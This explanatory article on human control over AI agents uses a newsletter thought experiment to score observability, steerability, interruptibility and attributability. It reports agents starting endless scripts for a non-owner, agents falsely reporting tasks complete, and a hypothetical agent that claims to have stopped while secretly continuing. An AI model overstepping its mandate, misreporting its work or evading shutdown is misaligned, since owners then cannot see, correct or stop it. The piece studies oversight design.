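# Degrees of human control over deployed AI agents, from supervised to rogue

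## AI agents and the people who answer for them

An AI agent is an AI model joined to software, tools and credentials so that it can take a series of actions towards a goal. Unlike a chatbot, which writes a reply and stops, an agent can search the web, run code, send email or make a payment, use the result to choose its next step, and continue for minutes or months. Some owners approve every action, some glance at the results once a week, and some have forgotten that the agent exists. News reports often call an agent "rogue" when it does something nobody wanted. The word can cover an agent whose owner would shut it down within the hour, an agent that has no owner, and an agent that acts to escape its owner.

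### The parts of an agent

Software agents that follow fixed rules have existed for a long time, but newer ones run on a large language model, which takes in text and predicts what text should come next. A model alone cannot send an email or open a file. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (Gertler, Novelli and Floridi, 2026) therefore argues that a model becomes an agent only inside a layer of software called the harness. At minimum, the harness supplies memory, which carries information from one use of the model to the next, and tools, which act on something outside the agent. It also runs a loop in which it sends the model a prompt, carries out the action that the model's output specifies, and adds the result to the next prompt.

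The model's output determines each step, so nobody can write down in advance what the agent will do. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) describes an agent's work as a path of separate steps, and two runs of the same agent on the same task may follow different paths. The risk of a step also depends on the steps before it. Sending an email is usually harmless, but it is much riskier if the agent has just read a confidential database.

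The harness makes a large difference to what a given model can do. Gertler and colleagues cite a test of 50 mobile programming tasks in which the same model, Claude Opus 4.5, scored 2% in one harness and 12% in another. With only 50 tasks, that may mean one success against six, and the comparison did not hold computing power equal. The harness also contains most of the limits on an agent. A sandbox determines which files and networks the agent can reach, and permissions determine which actions it may take there without asking. Either can fail while the other works, so an agent that never leaves its sandbox can still delete everything in it if its permissions are too loose.

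The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), gives a similar inventory. The May 2026 version added controls and activity logs to the core components of an agent, though only as things an agent "usually" has. An agent runs just as well without logs, but it is harder to find out afterwards what it did.

Someone also has to grant the agent credentials, meaning the passwords, keys and tokens that let it into accounts. The headline of Live Science's *Autonomy always begins with something a human hands it* comes from Loris Degioanni, founder of the security company Sysdig, who was referring to tasks, credentials, tools and access. He argues that people choose the goal and the means, and the agent fills in whatever the instructions leave open.

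Neither inventory has an entry for the computers an agent runs on or the money that pays for them. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) treats both as essential, because an agent needs computing power to run and computing power costs money. According to *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026), many of the most capable agents also depend on a model that a vendor hosts, often even when the operator is sophisticated or malicious. So an agent usually has at least one bill to pay, and an unpaid bill will often stop an agent that no person shuts down, though an agent that earns its own income may never miss a payment.

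### Why an agent keeps going after its user leaves

John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told the news agency Anadolu in August 2026 that the defining feature of agents is that they keep working after the person steps away, for example to shower or sleep. An agent can do this without wanting to continue, as long as the computer stays on and something starts the loop again.

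*Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of such systems, counts an agent as always-on if stored information from earlier runs shapes what it does next, whether it runs continuously, wakes on a schedule, or starts only when a user opens a session. An agent that runs day and night but wipes its memory between requests does not count, because it keeps no information that could authorise a later action.

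*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-week test of agents on rented cloud machines. The agents ran on OpenClaw, a free program that connects a language model to memory, tools, messaging and a scheduler. By default, OpenClaw wakes the agent every thirty minutes with a prompt to go through a checklist, and it can also start jobs at set times. In one test, a researcher who did not own the agent asked it to put a time stamp in one of its files and monitor whether the stamp went out of date. The agent started two background scripts, which had no end condition and so would keep running on a server that was not the researcher's. It then reported that the setup was complete.

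In the same study, however, people started most of what the agents did. The timers often failed, and even after repairs the researchers did not see the agents plan work for themselves without explicit instructions. The activity that continued after the user left was mostly ordinary scheduling that nobody had switched off.

Switching off an AI agent takes more than closing a window. *Privacy Preference Controls for Agentic Systems* (2026) describes a full exit, in which the agent would lose its access, its connections to other services, its scheduled jobs and its entry points when the task ends. The user would have to invoke or install it again to get more work from it. Under the proposal, a user could also keep an agent available but forbid it to start anything unasked or to extend its presence beyond the original task.

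### The parties around an agent

The developer is the organisation that trained the model. The operator configures the agent, gives it access and sets it running. The user gives it tasks or relies on its work. The host is the party whose computers, accounts or network the agent runs on, often a cloud company that knows little about what its customers run. An affected third party never asked for the agent but bears the consequences of its actions. For example, an Australian man's booking agent reportedly cancelled another gym customer's Pilates reservation to move the man up the waiting list.

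One person or company can hold several of these roles, and sources use different names for them. Shapira and colleagues call the developer the "provider" and the person who configures the agent the "owner", so their owner is also the operator. IMDA describes a longer supply chain, in which the companies that provide platforms and tools are listed separately. It still holds that the organisations that deploy agents, and the people who oversee them, remain accountable for what the agents do.

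### Ownership and mandate

An AI agent's owner is answerable for it, but owning an agent is different from deciding what it may do. In *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, Dias Ferreira (2026) separates the two more carefully than most writers do. He treats ownership as operational, so the owner is whoever keeps the agent running, directly or through an operator, and has the power to stop it. A mandate is the authority to act for someone, together with the limits on that authority. At minimum, it is a record that starts when the person the agent serves, whom he calls the principal, authorises it, and that the principal can revoke.

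The power to revoke an agent's mandate and the power to shut it down can belong to different parties. For example, a software vendor may run an agent that acts for a customer. If the customer revokes the mandate, the agent loses its authority to act for the customer but may keep running. If the vendor shuts the agent down, it stops even if the mandate is still in force. The principal answers for the agent's behaviour while a mandate is in force, and the owner answers for it when there is no mandate.

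Dias Ferreira calls an agent autonomous when nobody holds a mandate over it, however closely someone watches it. This definition oddly excludes a self-driving car whose owner sets the destination and can override the trip, but includes a program that learns a game by playing against itself, even though someone owns it and can shut it down. An autonomous agent can therefore still have an owner, and Dias Ferreira wants every agent, autonomous or not, to have an identifiable owner with an effective power to shut it down.

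The paper is purely theoretical, and its distinction is less clear in practice. Revoking a mandate changes what the agent is entitled to do, but the agent stops acting for the customer only if someone withdraws its credentials or changes its instructions, and that person may well be the owner. A customer whose vendor does not respond has the right to revoke the mandate but no way to stop the agent.

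### One newsletter in five versions

In *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules*, the law professor Frank Fagan (2026) imagines a program that collects news stories from the web, sorts them by topic, emails them to paying subscribers and takes in the fees. He compares it with a vending machine, which also sells without a shopkeeper, but somebody has to refill the machine, while the program produces its own newsletters. The program can also adjust itself, for instance by tracking which articles readers spend longest on. The example is simple enough to use for every degree of control.

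Fagan's program follows instructions that someone wrote in advance. Suppose instead that a small publisher gives the job to an AI agent, which chooses the stories, writes the copy, answers subscribers and pays its own server and model bills out of the fees. The publisher is the operator, user and owner. A cloud company is the host, and an AI company developed the model. The mandate is to cover shipping news, charge ten dollars a month and spend no more than two hundred.

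At the start the agent is supervised. The publisher reads each issue before it goes out, sees each payment, and can step in while the agent is working. If the agent writes that a solvent shipping line has gone bankrupt, she catches the error before any subscriber sees it.

After a few good months she stops reading issues in advance, which makes the agent unsupervised but owned. The issue goes out at six while she is asleep. The false bankruptcy story reaches subscribers, but she still reads the complaints and checks the bank statement, so she corrects it by lunchtime. She has given up the chance to intervene before harm occurs. This is a normal way to run an agent and need not be a lapse. IMDA describes several levels of human involvement, from a person who approves every action to one who only audits afterwards, and it concedes that continuously overseeing all agent workflows becomes impractical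 at scale.

Then the publisher takes another job. Her name is still on the account, but she no longer opens the inbox and nobody has taken over. The agent is now unwatched. The agent itself hasn't changed, but no one would notice a problem or be ready to respond to one. A complaint about the false story sits unread for weeks, and more false stories may follow. A determined complainant could still find the publisher and make her deal with the problem.

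The agent becomes ownerless when the publishing company dissolves, its records disappear, and no identifiable person or organisation holds the agent or answers for it. Fagan sees no reason why the program would stop if the record of its ownership were lost. This is true of the newsletter agent because subscriptions cover its costs, but a similar agent that ran on the publisher's credit card would stop when the card expired. The cloud company could still switch off the server, but it has little reason to check on the agent while the payments arrive. Fagan is interested in who should then acquire the agent, which is a question for property law.

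In the evading version, the agent acts to avoid detection, correction, tracing or shutdown. When the publisher orders it to stop, it reports that it has stopped but keeps sending issues where she will not see them. This version differs from the other four in the agent's conduct. In those four, the same software could have sent an identical issue, and only the people around it differed. Evasion does not have to come last, because an agent can evade an owner who is watching it, and one without an owner may never evade anyone.

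This version goes further than Fagan, who discusses evasion as something people design into a system to escape tax or regulation. It is also the hardest of the five to establish from outside. Shapira and colleagues saw agents report tasks as complete when the state of the computer showed they were not, but a false report like this can be a mistake. Calling the newsletter agent evading would require evidence that its actions served to keep it out of reach, not just a wrong message about having stopped.

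### Why the question became practical in 2026

By 2026 most of the pieces for open-ended automation of this kind were available to anyone willing to install them, although Fagan places such automation in the future. OpenClaw let individuals run a persistent agent with a scheduler. Moltbook, a social site restricted to agents, registered 2.6 million of them in its first weeks, according to Shapira and colleagues, though it is unclear how many were active or had an owner paying attention. Governments began to write rules for organisations that use agents. Singapore launched its framework in January, and MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) presents it as the world's first comprehensive guide of its kind. The US standards agency NIST followed in February with an initiative on agent identity, authorisation and security. By August several developers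 and Britain's AI Security Institute had reported agents acting outside their authorised bounds during tests, and debate shifted from what agents might do to who should have been able to stop them.

Thickstun warned against calling every such case "rogue AI", since in many of them the agent was pursuing its goal in a way its operator did not intend. The security expert Bruce Schneier, speaking to Anadolu for the same article, thought the cases had become too frequent to dismiss. Both can be right, but control has to be defined before anyone can say that people have lost it. In the newsletter example, the publisher might be able to see what her agent is doing but fail to steer it, or stop it but never learn whose instructions it was following. It is also unclear whether "rogue" should describe an agent that nobody watches, one that nobody owns, or only one that acts to evade control.

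## Four parts of control: seeing, steering, stopping and tracing

The newsletter publisher controls her agent if she can see what it is doing, change what it does and stop it, and if anyone it harms can trace it to her. She can lose any one of these and keep the others, so whether the agent is "under control" rarely has a yes-or-no answer, but she can measure each of the four separately.

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) considers whether control means dictating what other things do or achieving what one wants, and favors the second meaning. By that definition, the publisher has control as long as she gets the newsletter she wanted, even if she never looks at it. Control over the agent itself is narrower, and she can have either kind without the other. She might get good issues for a year from an agent nobody watches, or lose every subscriber with one that obeys her. The narrower kind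 is still more useful for judging an agent, because someone can test it before anything goes wrong.

### Defining and measuring the parts

Observability is how completely and how soon a responsible person can learn what an agent is doing. Its most useful measure is detection delay, the time from the agent's first wrong action until a responsible person knows about it. An unread alert does not end the delay. Detection delay covers only errors that are discovered, so it should be reported with the share of the agent's actions that leave a record someone could read. If the publisher hears about bad headlines within a minute but the agent's payments leave no record, the one-minute figure is misleading.

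Steerability is how reliably a new instruction or correction changes what a running agent does. The natural measure is the share of corrections the agent obeys within a set number of actions, such as ten. *Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research* (2026) describes a test in which a user intervenes at a chosen point in a task and the tester looks at how the agent's course of action changes. Obeying an order to do what the agent was about to do anyway is not evidence of steerability. The paper finds that current coding agents support steering only weakly, which leaves users to choose between full autonomy and constant supervision.

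It also matters who gives the correction. *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs* (2026) separates authorised steerability, where builders and users reliably get the behaviour they intend, from unauthorised steerability, where attackers get behaviour that the rules forbid. If a test counted corrections from anyone, an agent that obeys everyone would score 100%. The test should therefore count only corrections from people with the authority to give them, and separately count the unauthorised instructions that the agent follows. For example, a researcher got one of Shapira and colleagues' agents to start two endless scripts without being its owner.

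Interruptibility is how quickly and completely someone can halt an agent and its effects in progress. It is measured by time to full halt, from the order to the last effect. If the publisher presses stop when half the subscribers have received an issue, the halt is complete only when the last queued email has been sent or cancelled. *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance* (2025) notes that designers have to choose whether an interrupted agent aborts at once or finishes its current step, and how to undo what it has just done. Undoing requires more than stopping, since even an immediate halt leaves the emails already delivered in people's inboxes. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (2026), a report by Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly for the Institute for Security and Technology, defines loss of control as a state in which the operator can no longer prevent, constrain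 or revert unwanted outcomes.

A person can tell an agent to stop, but can often also stop it without its cooperation, by withdrawing its credentials or switching off the computer. Stopping also asks less of the person than steering does. The publisher can stop her agent knowing only that something is wrong, but to steer it she has to know what it should do instead. *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* (2026) sorts interventions into six levels. At the lowest level, someone pauses the system and decides only when it should resume, as when a warehouse holds back an order until a storm has passed. At the next level, a driver takes over the car until it is past a construction site, which takes slightly more mental effort.

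Attributability is how reliably someone can trace an agent's actions to a person or organisation that answers for them. It can be measured by giving an outsider a hundred of the agent's emails and payments and counting how many they can trace, within a week, to a party that accepts responsibility. Finding a name is not enough, because it may belong to a company that no longer exists.

Each of these numbers should be given for a named person or company. The publisher may be able to stop the newsletter within a minute and rewrite its instructions. The cloud company can stop it but can't rewrite its instructions, and a subscriber can do neither.

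Other writers divide control differently. *Position* (2026), a paper on why AI safety requires effective controllability, lists authority, interruptibility, runtime enforceability, persistence and auditability. Authority means that a safety limit overrides a conflicting user request, and persistence means that a correction still holds after a long session. Steering depends on both. Auditability combines seeing and tracing because it requires logs that support both inspection and attribution. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which has more than 100 contributors, gives ten principles for managing agents, including separate entries for traceable identity, auditability, interruptibility, legibility and human oversight. Control doesn't have to be divided into four parts, but seeing and tracing are worth separating because they often serve different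 people. An owner needs to see what her agent is doing, while a stranger it has injured needs to find the owner.

### Losing one part at a time

Suppose the newsletter agent answers subscribers' questions without sending the publisher a copy. She can correct the agent, she can stop it in a minute, and every reply carries her company's name and address, so the only part of control she lacks is observability. The agent starts quoting the wrong refund terms in March, and she doesn't find out until June.

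If she instead gets a copy of everything but her corrections don't stick, the agent lacks steerability. She tells it to drop cruise ships and it confirms the change, but the next issue leads with a cruise ship because an older instruction in its memory outweighs hers. She can still switch the agent off at any time, and everyone knows whose newsletter it is, but she has to accept the agent as it is or do without it.

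An agent can also be visible, obedient and traceable but hard to stop. Suppose it hands each finished newsletter issue to a bulk-mail service that sends for six hours and accepts no cancellations. The publisher spots an error in the first minute and tells the agent to write the next issue differently. The agent complies, but the service keeps sending the current issue for the rest of the six hours.

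Attributability is the easiest part for an operator to overlook, because she may not need it herself. If the publisher runs the newsletter under a false name and pays with a prepaid card, she can still read each issue, correct the agent and halt it at once. But the shipping line that the newsletter wrongly declared bankrupt can't find out whom to sue.

### How the parts depend on one another

These cases show that the parts can exist separately, but not that each is useful alone. A person cannot use a stop button for a problem nobody has noticed. Suppose the publisher notices 40% of serious errors in time and halts the agent in 95% of those cases. She then stops 38% of serious errors. A perfect stop button would raise that to 40%, while noticing 80% of the errors with the original button would raise it to 76%.

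Steering depends on seeing, because the person in charge has to know what to correct and then whether the correction worked. Tracing depends on records, and stopping can depend on tracing. If one of forty agents under a customer account misbehaves, the host has to work out which one it is or stop them all. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) combines these dependencies, saying that to intervene, people need to observe the activity, identify its sources, have real authority, and be able to interrupt the right components while essential functions continue. People can pause a newsletter for a week, but they may leave a working stop button unused if it would shut down a hospital's scheduling system.

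Seeing does not depend on stopping in the same way, since a person can watch an agent closely and have no power over it. That person may still get the blame. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) considers people who lacked the authority to halt an action, access to the relevant information, the tools to change anything or the time to step in. If they are held responsible anyway, responsibility has "followed proximity rather than control". One remedy in the book is to move responsibility to whoever already holds the controls. A high attributability score can therefore also mislead, if every action is promptly traced to someone who could not have prevented it.

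### The control loop

Safety engineers have a standard model of how these parts fit together, and *STAMP/STPA informed characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) applies it to AI. STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes) treats an accident as a failure to keep a system within safe limits, which can happen even when no component has broken. STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis) is the method for identifying in advance how that could happen.

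The control loop has four components. A controller decides what to do, an actuator carries the command to the controlled process, and a sensor sends feedback about the process to the controller, which then decides again. The controller needs a rule for choosing actions and a process model, a set of beliefs about how the process works. For the newsletter, the publisher is the controller, and her instructions and account settings are the actuator. The controlled process is the agent with its mailing list and bank account, and the sensor is her inbox, logs and bank statement.

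Observability depends on the sensor. Steerability and interruptibility depend on the actuator and on what the agent does with a command. The EU's wording for what humans might lose, the ability to "direct, modify, or shut down" a model, covers commands but not feedback. Attributability is not part of the loop, because the diagram starts with the controller already in place. It concerns whether anyone is in that position and whether an outsider could find them. In the ownerless newsletter, every component other than the controller may work perfectly.

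STPA sorts unsafe control actions into four kinds. The publisher might fail to order a stop when one is needed. She might order one needlessly, suspending the agent over a true story so that subscribers miss news of a port closure. She might order it too late. Or she might keep it in place for the wrong length of time, for instance by switching the agent back on before she has fixed the fault. Barrett and colleagues single out timing and duration as potentially the most difficult, because an AI system can work much faster than the person controlling it.

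The paper also describes how each component can fail. A sensor can return feedback that is wrong, late or missing. An actuator can delay or lose a command. The agent may receive a command and not carry it out, and in one of the paper's scenarios it ignores the command because obeying would break a safety limit. That agent would score lower on steerability even though its refusal made the system safer, so a perfect score is not always desirable.

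The controller can fail as well. Her process model may be out of date, so she may believe the agent still checks each story against two sources, months after a software update ended the practice. Or she may see the problem and choose not to press a working stop button because she needs the newsletter's income to pay her rent. Barrett and colleagues describe economic, operational, political and psychological versions of this dependence. None of the four measures would detect it, because they cover what a person can do, not whether she will do it.

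The worked example is a hypothetical intelligence agency whose agent reads suspects' chats and flags bomb threats. The human controllers sensibly sample both flagged and unflagged conversations, since any threats the agent missed would be among the unflagged ones. They can still miscalculate the agent's error rate, or add a keyword to improve detection and find that it makes the agent less accurate overall.

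Control can also weaken gradually. Drawing on the safety engineer Nancy Leveson, Barrett and colleagues argue that organisations grow complacent when nothing has gone wrong for a while, and that after an accident, investigators tend to address the event that set it off and leave the slow decline alone. The publisher's slide from reading every issue to never opening the inbox fits this pattern, and her control need not have failed on any single day. The analysis covers only one kind of loop, with human controllers and a system already in operation, and it leaves out interactions between agents.

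### How delay adds up

The effect of delays is easy to underestimate without numbers, so here is an example with invented figures. An agent that takes 20 actions a minute starts doing something wrong. An alert fires after 30 minutes, a person reads it 480 minutes later, and revoking the agent's access takes another 10 minutes. The agent keeps acting during all three delays, so it takes 20 × (30 + 480 + 10) = 10,400 actions before it is stopped.

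| Delay | Minutes | Actions |
|---|---|---|
| From the first wrong action to the alert | 30 | 600 |
| From the alert to a person reading it | 480 | 9,600 |
| From reading to completed revocation | 10 | 200 |
| Total | 520 | 10,400 |

The agent takes 20 actions a minute throughout, so the longest delay matters most. The eight hours in which the alert sits unread account for 92% of the total. A perfect detector and an instant off switch would remove the other two delays, but the agent would still take 9,600 actions. If someone on call read the alert within 15 minutes and nothing else changed, the total would fall to 1,100. Revoking access automatically when the alert fires would reduce it to 800, but false alarms would then stop the agent too.

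This agent is highly interruptible but poorly observable. Its time to full halt is 10 minutes, while its detection delay is 510 minutes. An operator who tested only the off switch would be reassured, because that test does not measure the detection delay.

The calculation assumes that every action does about the same harm. If the most harmful action, such as deleting a customer database, comes first, shortening the delays doesn't help, and only a limit set in advance would prevent it. The calculation also assumes that someone can respond usefully. *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* cautions that including a human does not guarantee that the human will be effective when a system works at a pace and scale far beyond human capabilities.

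Some harm never triggers an alert. In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) imagine an agent that manages a research-group leader's correspondence, handling dozens of items an hour. The agent has a good reason for declining each meeting, such as a slot that is already full. But over a week, most of the refusals fall on students, who tend to ask at short notice, a pattern the leader would never have approved. Having the leader approve every action would defeat the purpose of the agent, while checking the totals periodically may reveal the pattern too late.

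They propose that she do much of the overseeing beforehand, by writing down what the agent is for, what it may not do, which considerations should guide it in unclear cases, and when it must hand a decision back to her. Afterwards she would inspect what it did and revise the document. She would still need alerts, but she could use the document to decide in advance what should trigger one, such as three refusals to students in a week.

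### Meaningful human control

Baum and colleagues build on a theory that Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven developed for the debate on autonomous weapons in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). Many states and scholars had agreed that humans should keep "meaningful" control over the use of force, but policymakers and engineers lacked a detailed account of what that meant. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven argue that being part of the process is not enough, since someone who pushes a button by reflex whenever a light comes on controls very little. They set two necessary conditions for meaningful control, tracking and tracing.

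Under the tracking condition, a system must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the relevant people and to the facts that bear on those reasons, so that it would have behaved differently if the reasons or facts had been different. One of their examples is an image classifier that told wolves from huskies without a mistake, but did so by looking for snow in the background. It would have labelled a husky in the snow as a wolf. The newsletter agent could similarly print true stories for months by copying a reliable news agency. When the agency made a mistake, the agent would print the false bankruptcy story, because it had never responded to the publisher's reason for wanting the truth.

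The tracing condition requires that the outcome be traceable to at least one human in the chain of design and operation. In Baum and colleagues' restatement, that person understands what the system can do and is in a suitable position to bear moral responsibility for it. A drunk driver may be unable to control the car when it crashes, but she is responsible because she chose to drink knowing she would drive. Likewise, the publisher who is asleep when the false story goes out is responsible for it because she chose to let issues go out unread. If a pilot has checked his collision-avoidance system properly and it still prevents him from doing what he should, its designers may be responsible instead.

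Tracking resembles steerability but concerns what an agent would do without a correction rather than how it responds to one. *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems* draws a similar contrast with classic engineering theories of control, which emphasise the causal link between a controller and a machine. Tracing also requires more than attributability. If the publisher installed the agent on a friend's advice and never learned what it could do, every email could still be attributed to her, but she would lack the understanding that tracing requires.

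The theory is less strict about time. A system may satisfy the tracking condition by responding to the reasons of its designers or of lawmakers, even when it does not track those of its operator. An agent that nobody has looked at for a year might therefore meet both conditions, despite a very long detection delay. The conditions are also hard to test. *Meaningful human control* (2021), a paper on how to build the theory into real systems, observed that nobody had yet specified general system properties for putting the conditions into practice. Interviews are one way to test them. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* cites a study that applied both conditions by interviewing 103 users of Tesla's driver-assistance features, and suggests asking the people around a coding agent when they believe it needs human approval. If their answers differ, they do not share an understanding of who is responsible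 for what.

Baum and colleagues discuss an objection from the philosopher Veluwenkamp, who argues that a system under meaningful control must track reasons that actually count for or against an action, not just whatever motivates its owner. But some of these reasons may apply to everybody. For example, if a false story would ruin a company, anyone has a reason not to print it. An agent that responds to this reason is not tracking any particular person's reasons, so the tracking condition cannot help establish who is responsible.

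They reply that a person's reasons come from the roles she holds. Anyone may have a reason not to spread a falsehood, but the publisher has a duty to check the story because she is its publisher, and an agent that responds to that duty is tracking her reasons. They accept that this limits their account to cases in which somebody holds the role. The reply seems to work for a newsletter with a publisher, but it doesn't work for an ownerless one, because nobody holds the role. Responsibility is hardest to settle in such cases. The tracing condition may still help there, if it leads back to whoever dissolved the company and left the agent running.

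### Scoring the five newsletters

Each of the five versions of the newsletter gets a score for each part of control, from 0 (absent) to 2 (full). The scores are judgements about an invented case, and where there is a publisher, they rate how much control she has.

| Version | Observability | Steerability | Interruptibility | Attributability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Unsupervised but owned | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
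| Unwatched | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Ownerless | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Evading | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

The top three rows differ only in observability. The publisher who has stopped opening her inbox could still correct or halt the agent as quickly as before, once she knew she had to. Someone auditing her settings and permissions would find nothing wrong.

The ownerless agent scores 0 for observability because no responsible person is left to observe it, even though subscribers read every issue. It scores 1 for interruptibility because the cloud company can switch off the server. The evading agent still gets full marks for attributability as long as its emails can be traced to the publisher's company. It scores 0 for interruptibility because it kept running after the publisher ordered it to stop, and she cannot be sure that switching off the server she knows about would stop it.

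One state gives people more control than another if it scores at least as high on every part and higher on at least one. By this rule, the supervised newsletter agent ranks highest, followed by the unsupervised one and then the unwatched one, with the ownerless and evading versions below all three. Those last two can't be ranked against each other, because the ownerless agent is easier to stop and the evading agent is easier to trace. Mathematicians call a ranking that leaves some pairs unordered a partial order.

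The gap is wider if the ownerless agent works in plain view. Suppose it posts each of its actions on a public page that an employee of the cloud company watches all day. Its observability rises to 2. With all four parts weighted equally, the ownerless agent totals 3 and the evading agent 2, so the ownerless agent appears to be under more control. Doubling the weight of attributability puts the evading agent ahead by 4 to 3. The ownerless agent also no longer ranks below the unwatched newsletter, because somebody is now watching it.

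A single scale hides how much weight each part of control gets. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues propose warning levels from 0 to 5 for loss of control across the whole field, which is a reasonable way to tell a government how worried to be. Level 2 covers isolated incidents in real use, while level 5 combines ineffective correction with harm at scale. An agent that ignored every correction but harmed only a few people would show features of both. Anyone applying such a scale to single agents has to decide how much tracing counts relative to stopping, and people will disagree for good reasons. The shipping line that wants compensation may give tracing double weight, whereas the cloud company mainly needs to know whether it can switch the agent off.

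## How developers, operators and hosts divide control

The scores for the five newsletters measured only the publisher's control, but she shares control of her agent with other parties. The AI company can cut off the model, the cloud company can switch off the server, and the bank can freeze the account. Even the shipping line that the newsletter wronged can block the agent's emails.

### What each party can do

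The publisher's agent sends each prompt to the developer's computers, so the developer can read the model's inputs and outputs if it keeps logs and its contracts allow it. It can also retrain the model or close the publisher's account. But it can't see what the harness does with an output, and a false story about a bankruptcy is hard to tell from a true one in its logs.

The publisher, as operator, has the widest control. She sets the instructions, schedule, permissions and credentials, and she can withdraw all of them. She can't alter the model and has to accept whatever changes its developer makes.

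Suppose the operator hires an editor to assign the agent its stories. The editor is a user. She can change today's task and perhaps press a stop button, but she can't cancel the schedule or withdraw a password she never had.

The cloud company that hosts the agent sees the server's workload and which addresses it contacts, usually without knowing why. It can switch the server off in seconds. A payment provider sees amounts, dates and payees, and can freeze an account, though the agent may keep working until its next bill falls due. Because banks in most countries must verify their customers' identities, the payment provider may also be best able to name the owner. An identity provider runs the agent's login for other services. It can revoke that login to shut the agent out of several services at once, but it sees little of what the agent does after signing in.

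An affected third party often learns of the harm before anyone else. The shipping line knows at once that the claim that it is bankrupt is false, but it can only act on its own systems and complain to the other parties.

| Party | Can see | Can change | Can stop | Can trace the agent to | Cannot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Prompts and outputs | The model's behaviour | Access to the model | The customer account | See what happens to an output |
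| Operator | Instructions, logs, accounts | Instructions, tools, permissions | The agent | Itself | Alter the model or recall sent emails |
| User | Replies and finished work | The current task | The current task, if there is a stop button | The operator, if named | Withdraw credentials or cancel schedules |
| Host | Computing load, connections, bills | Limits on computing and network use | The server | The customer who rents it | Tell what the agent is for |
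| Payment provider | Amounts, dates, payees | Spending limits | Payments | The account holder | Halt work already paid for |
| Identity provider | Sign-ins | Which services the login opens | The login | Whoever registered it | See activity after sign-in |
| Affected third party | The harm | Its own defences | The agent's access to its own systems | Whatever name the agent gives | Reach the agent anywhere else |

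These entries describe what each party could do technically. A contract or a privacy law may forbid some of it.

### When the operator downloads the model

Some developers release a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, so anyone can download and run the model. If the publisher's agent runs on such a copy, the developer's row in the table is almost empty. The developer receives no prompts, has no access to cut off and may not know that the publisher exists. It can release a corrected version but can't make her install it. It could sue her for breaking the licence if it found her. Its remaining influence is whatever it trained into the model before release, and a skilled operator can train some of that away.

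The control that the developer loses passes to the publisher. She can keep every prompt private and alter the model, and no vendor can change or withdraw it without warning. If she rents a server, the cloud company is now the only outsider that can halt the whole agent at once. If she runs the agent on a computer at home, she is also the host, and outsiders can only freeze its payments, revoke its logins or cut its internet connection. Whether the agent ends up under more or less control depends on how well she manages it.

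### One lever is enough to stop an agent

Any one party with a working lever can stop an agent, so the chance that somebody does so depends on all of them together. Each party has to learn of the problem in time, decide to act, and have a lever that works. Multiplying the chances of those three steps gives the chance that this party stops the agent. The agent keeps running only if every party fails, so

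P(stop) = 1 − ∏(1 − knows × willing × effective)

where ∏ means multiplying the bracket for every party. The formula assumes that the parties succeed or fail independently of one another. Here are some invented values for an agent whose operator seldom checks on it.

| Party | Knows | Willing | Effective | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | 0.50 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.45 |
| Operator | 0.30 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.24 |
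| Host | 0.10 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.09 |

The probability that the developer, operator and host all fail to stop the agent is 0.55 × 0.76 × 0.91 = 0.38, so the chance that at least one of them stops it is 0.62. If the operator runs downloaded weights and the developer can no longer stop the agent, the chance falls to 1 − 0.76 × 0.91 = 0.31. It might fall less in practice, because an operator who has lost the developer's backing might watch the agent more closely.

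Independence is a strong assumption, because all three parties might learn of the trouble from the same newspaper story, or each might leave the matter to the others. If the operator and host would act only in cases where the developer would also act, the chance is 0.45. If no two of them would ever act in the same case, it is 0.45 + 0.24 + 0.09 = 0.78. Given the same three products, the chance could therefore be anywhere from 0.45 to 0.78.

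In the example, the parties lack knowledge more often than anything else they need to stop the agent. If the first party to find out immediately told the other two, all three would know whenever any one of them did, which is in 1 − 0.50 × 0.70 × 0.90 = 68.5% of cases. Nearly all of those cases would end in a stop, raising the overall share of cases that do from 62% to 68%.

Giving more parties the power to shut down an agent also makes a wrongful shutdown more likely. If three parties each have an independent 5% chance per year of wrongly shutting down a healthy agent, the agent has about a 14% chance of being wrongly shut down each year.

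Steering an agent differs from stopping it because people may give different corrections that cancel each other out. Suppose a publisher wants more stories about port accidents, but her editor has told the agent to avoid them, and the developer has trained the model to be cautious about naming the injured. The publisher gets the coverage she wants only if she reaches an agreement with the editor and works within the developer's limits. If three parties each had to accept a correction, and each independently did so 80% of the time, it would take effect only 51% of the time.

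Observing an agent requires the parties involved to share records. An investigator tracing the false bankruptcy story would need the developer's log of the prompt, the publisher's list of sources, the host's record of which sites the server contacted, and the shipping line's confirmation that it is solvent. Degioanni told Live Science that real oversight cannot rely on an agent's own reports and needs records that nobody can modify. Another company often holds these records and may have privacy duties or trade secrets to protect, so some will never reach the investigator.

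### What suppliers disclose

An operator's control also depends on what the agent's developer has built and documented. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) records 45 facts about each of 30 prominent agents as of the end of 2025. It draws on public documents and correspondence with the companies, not on tests of the agents, so a control missing from the index, such as a stop button, may exist but be undocumented. The companies had four weeks to correct the entries, but they sent substantive comments on only four of the 30 agents.

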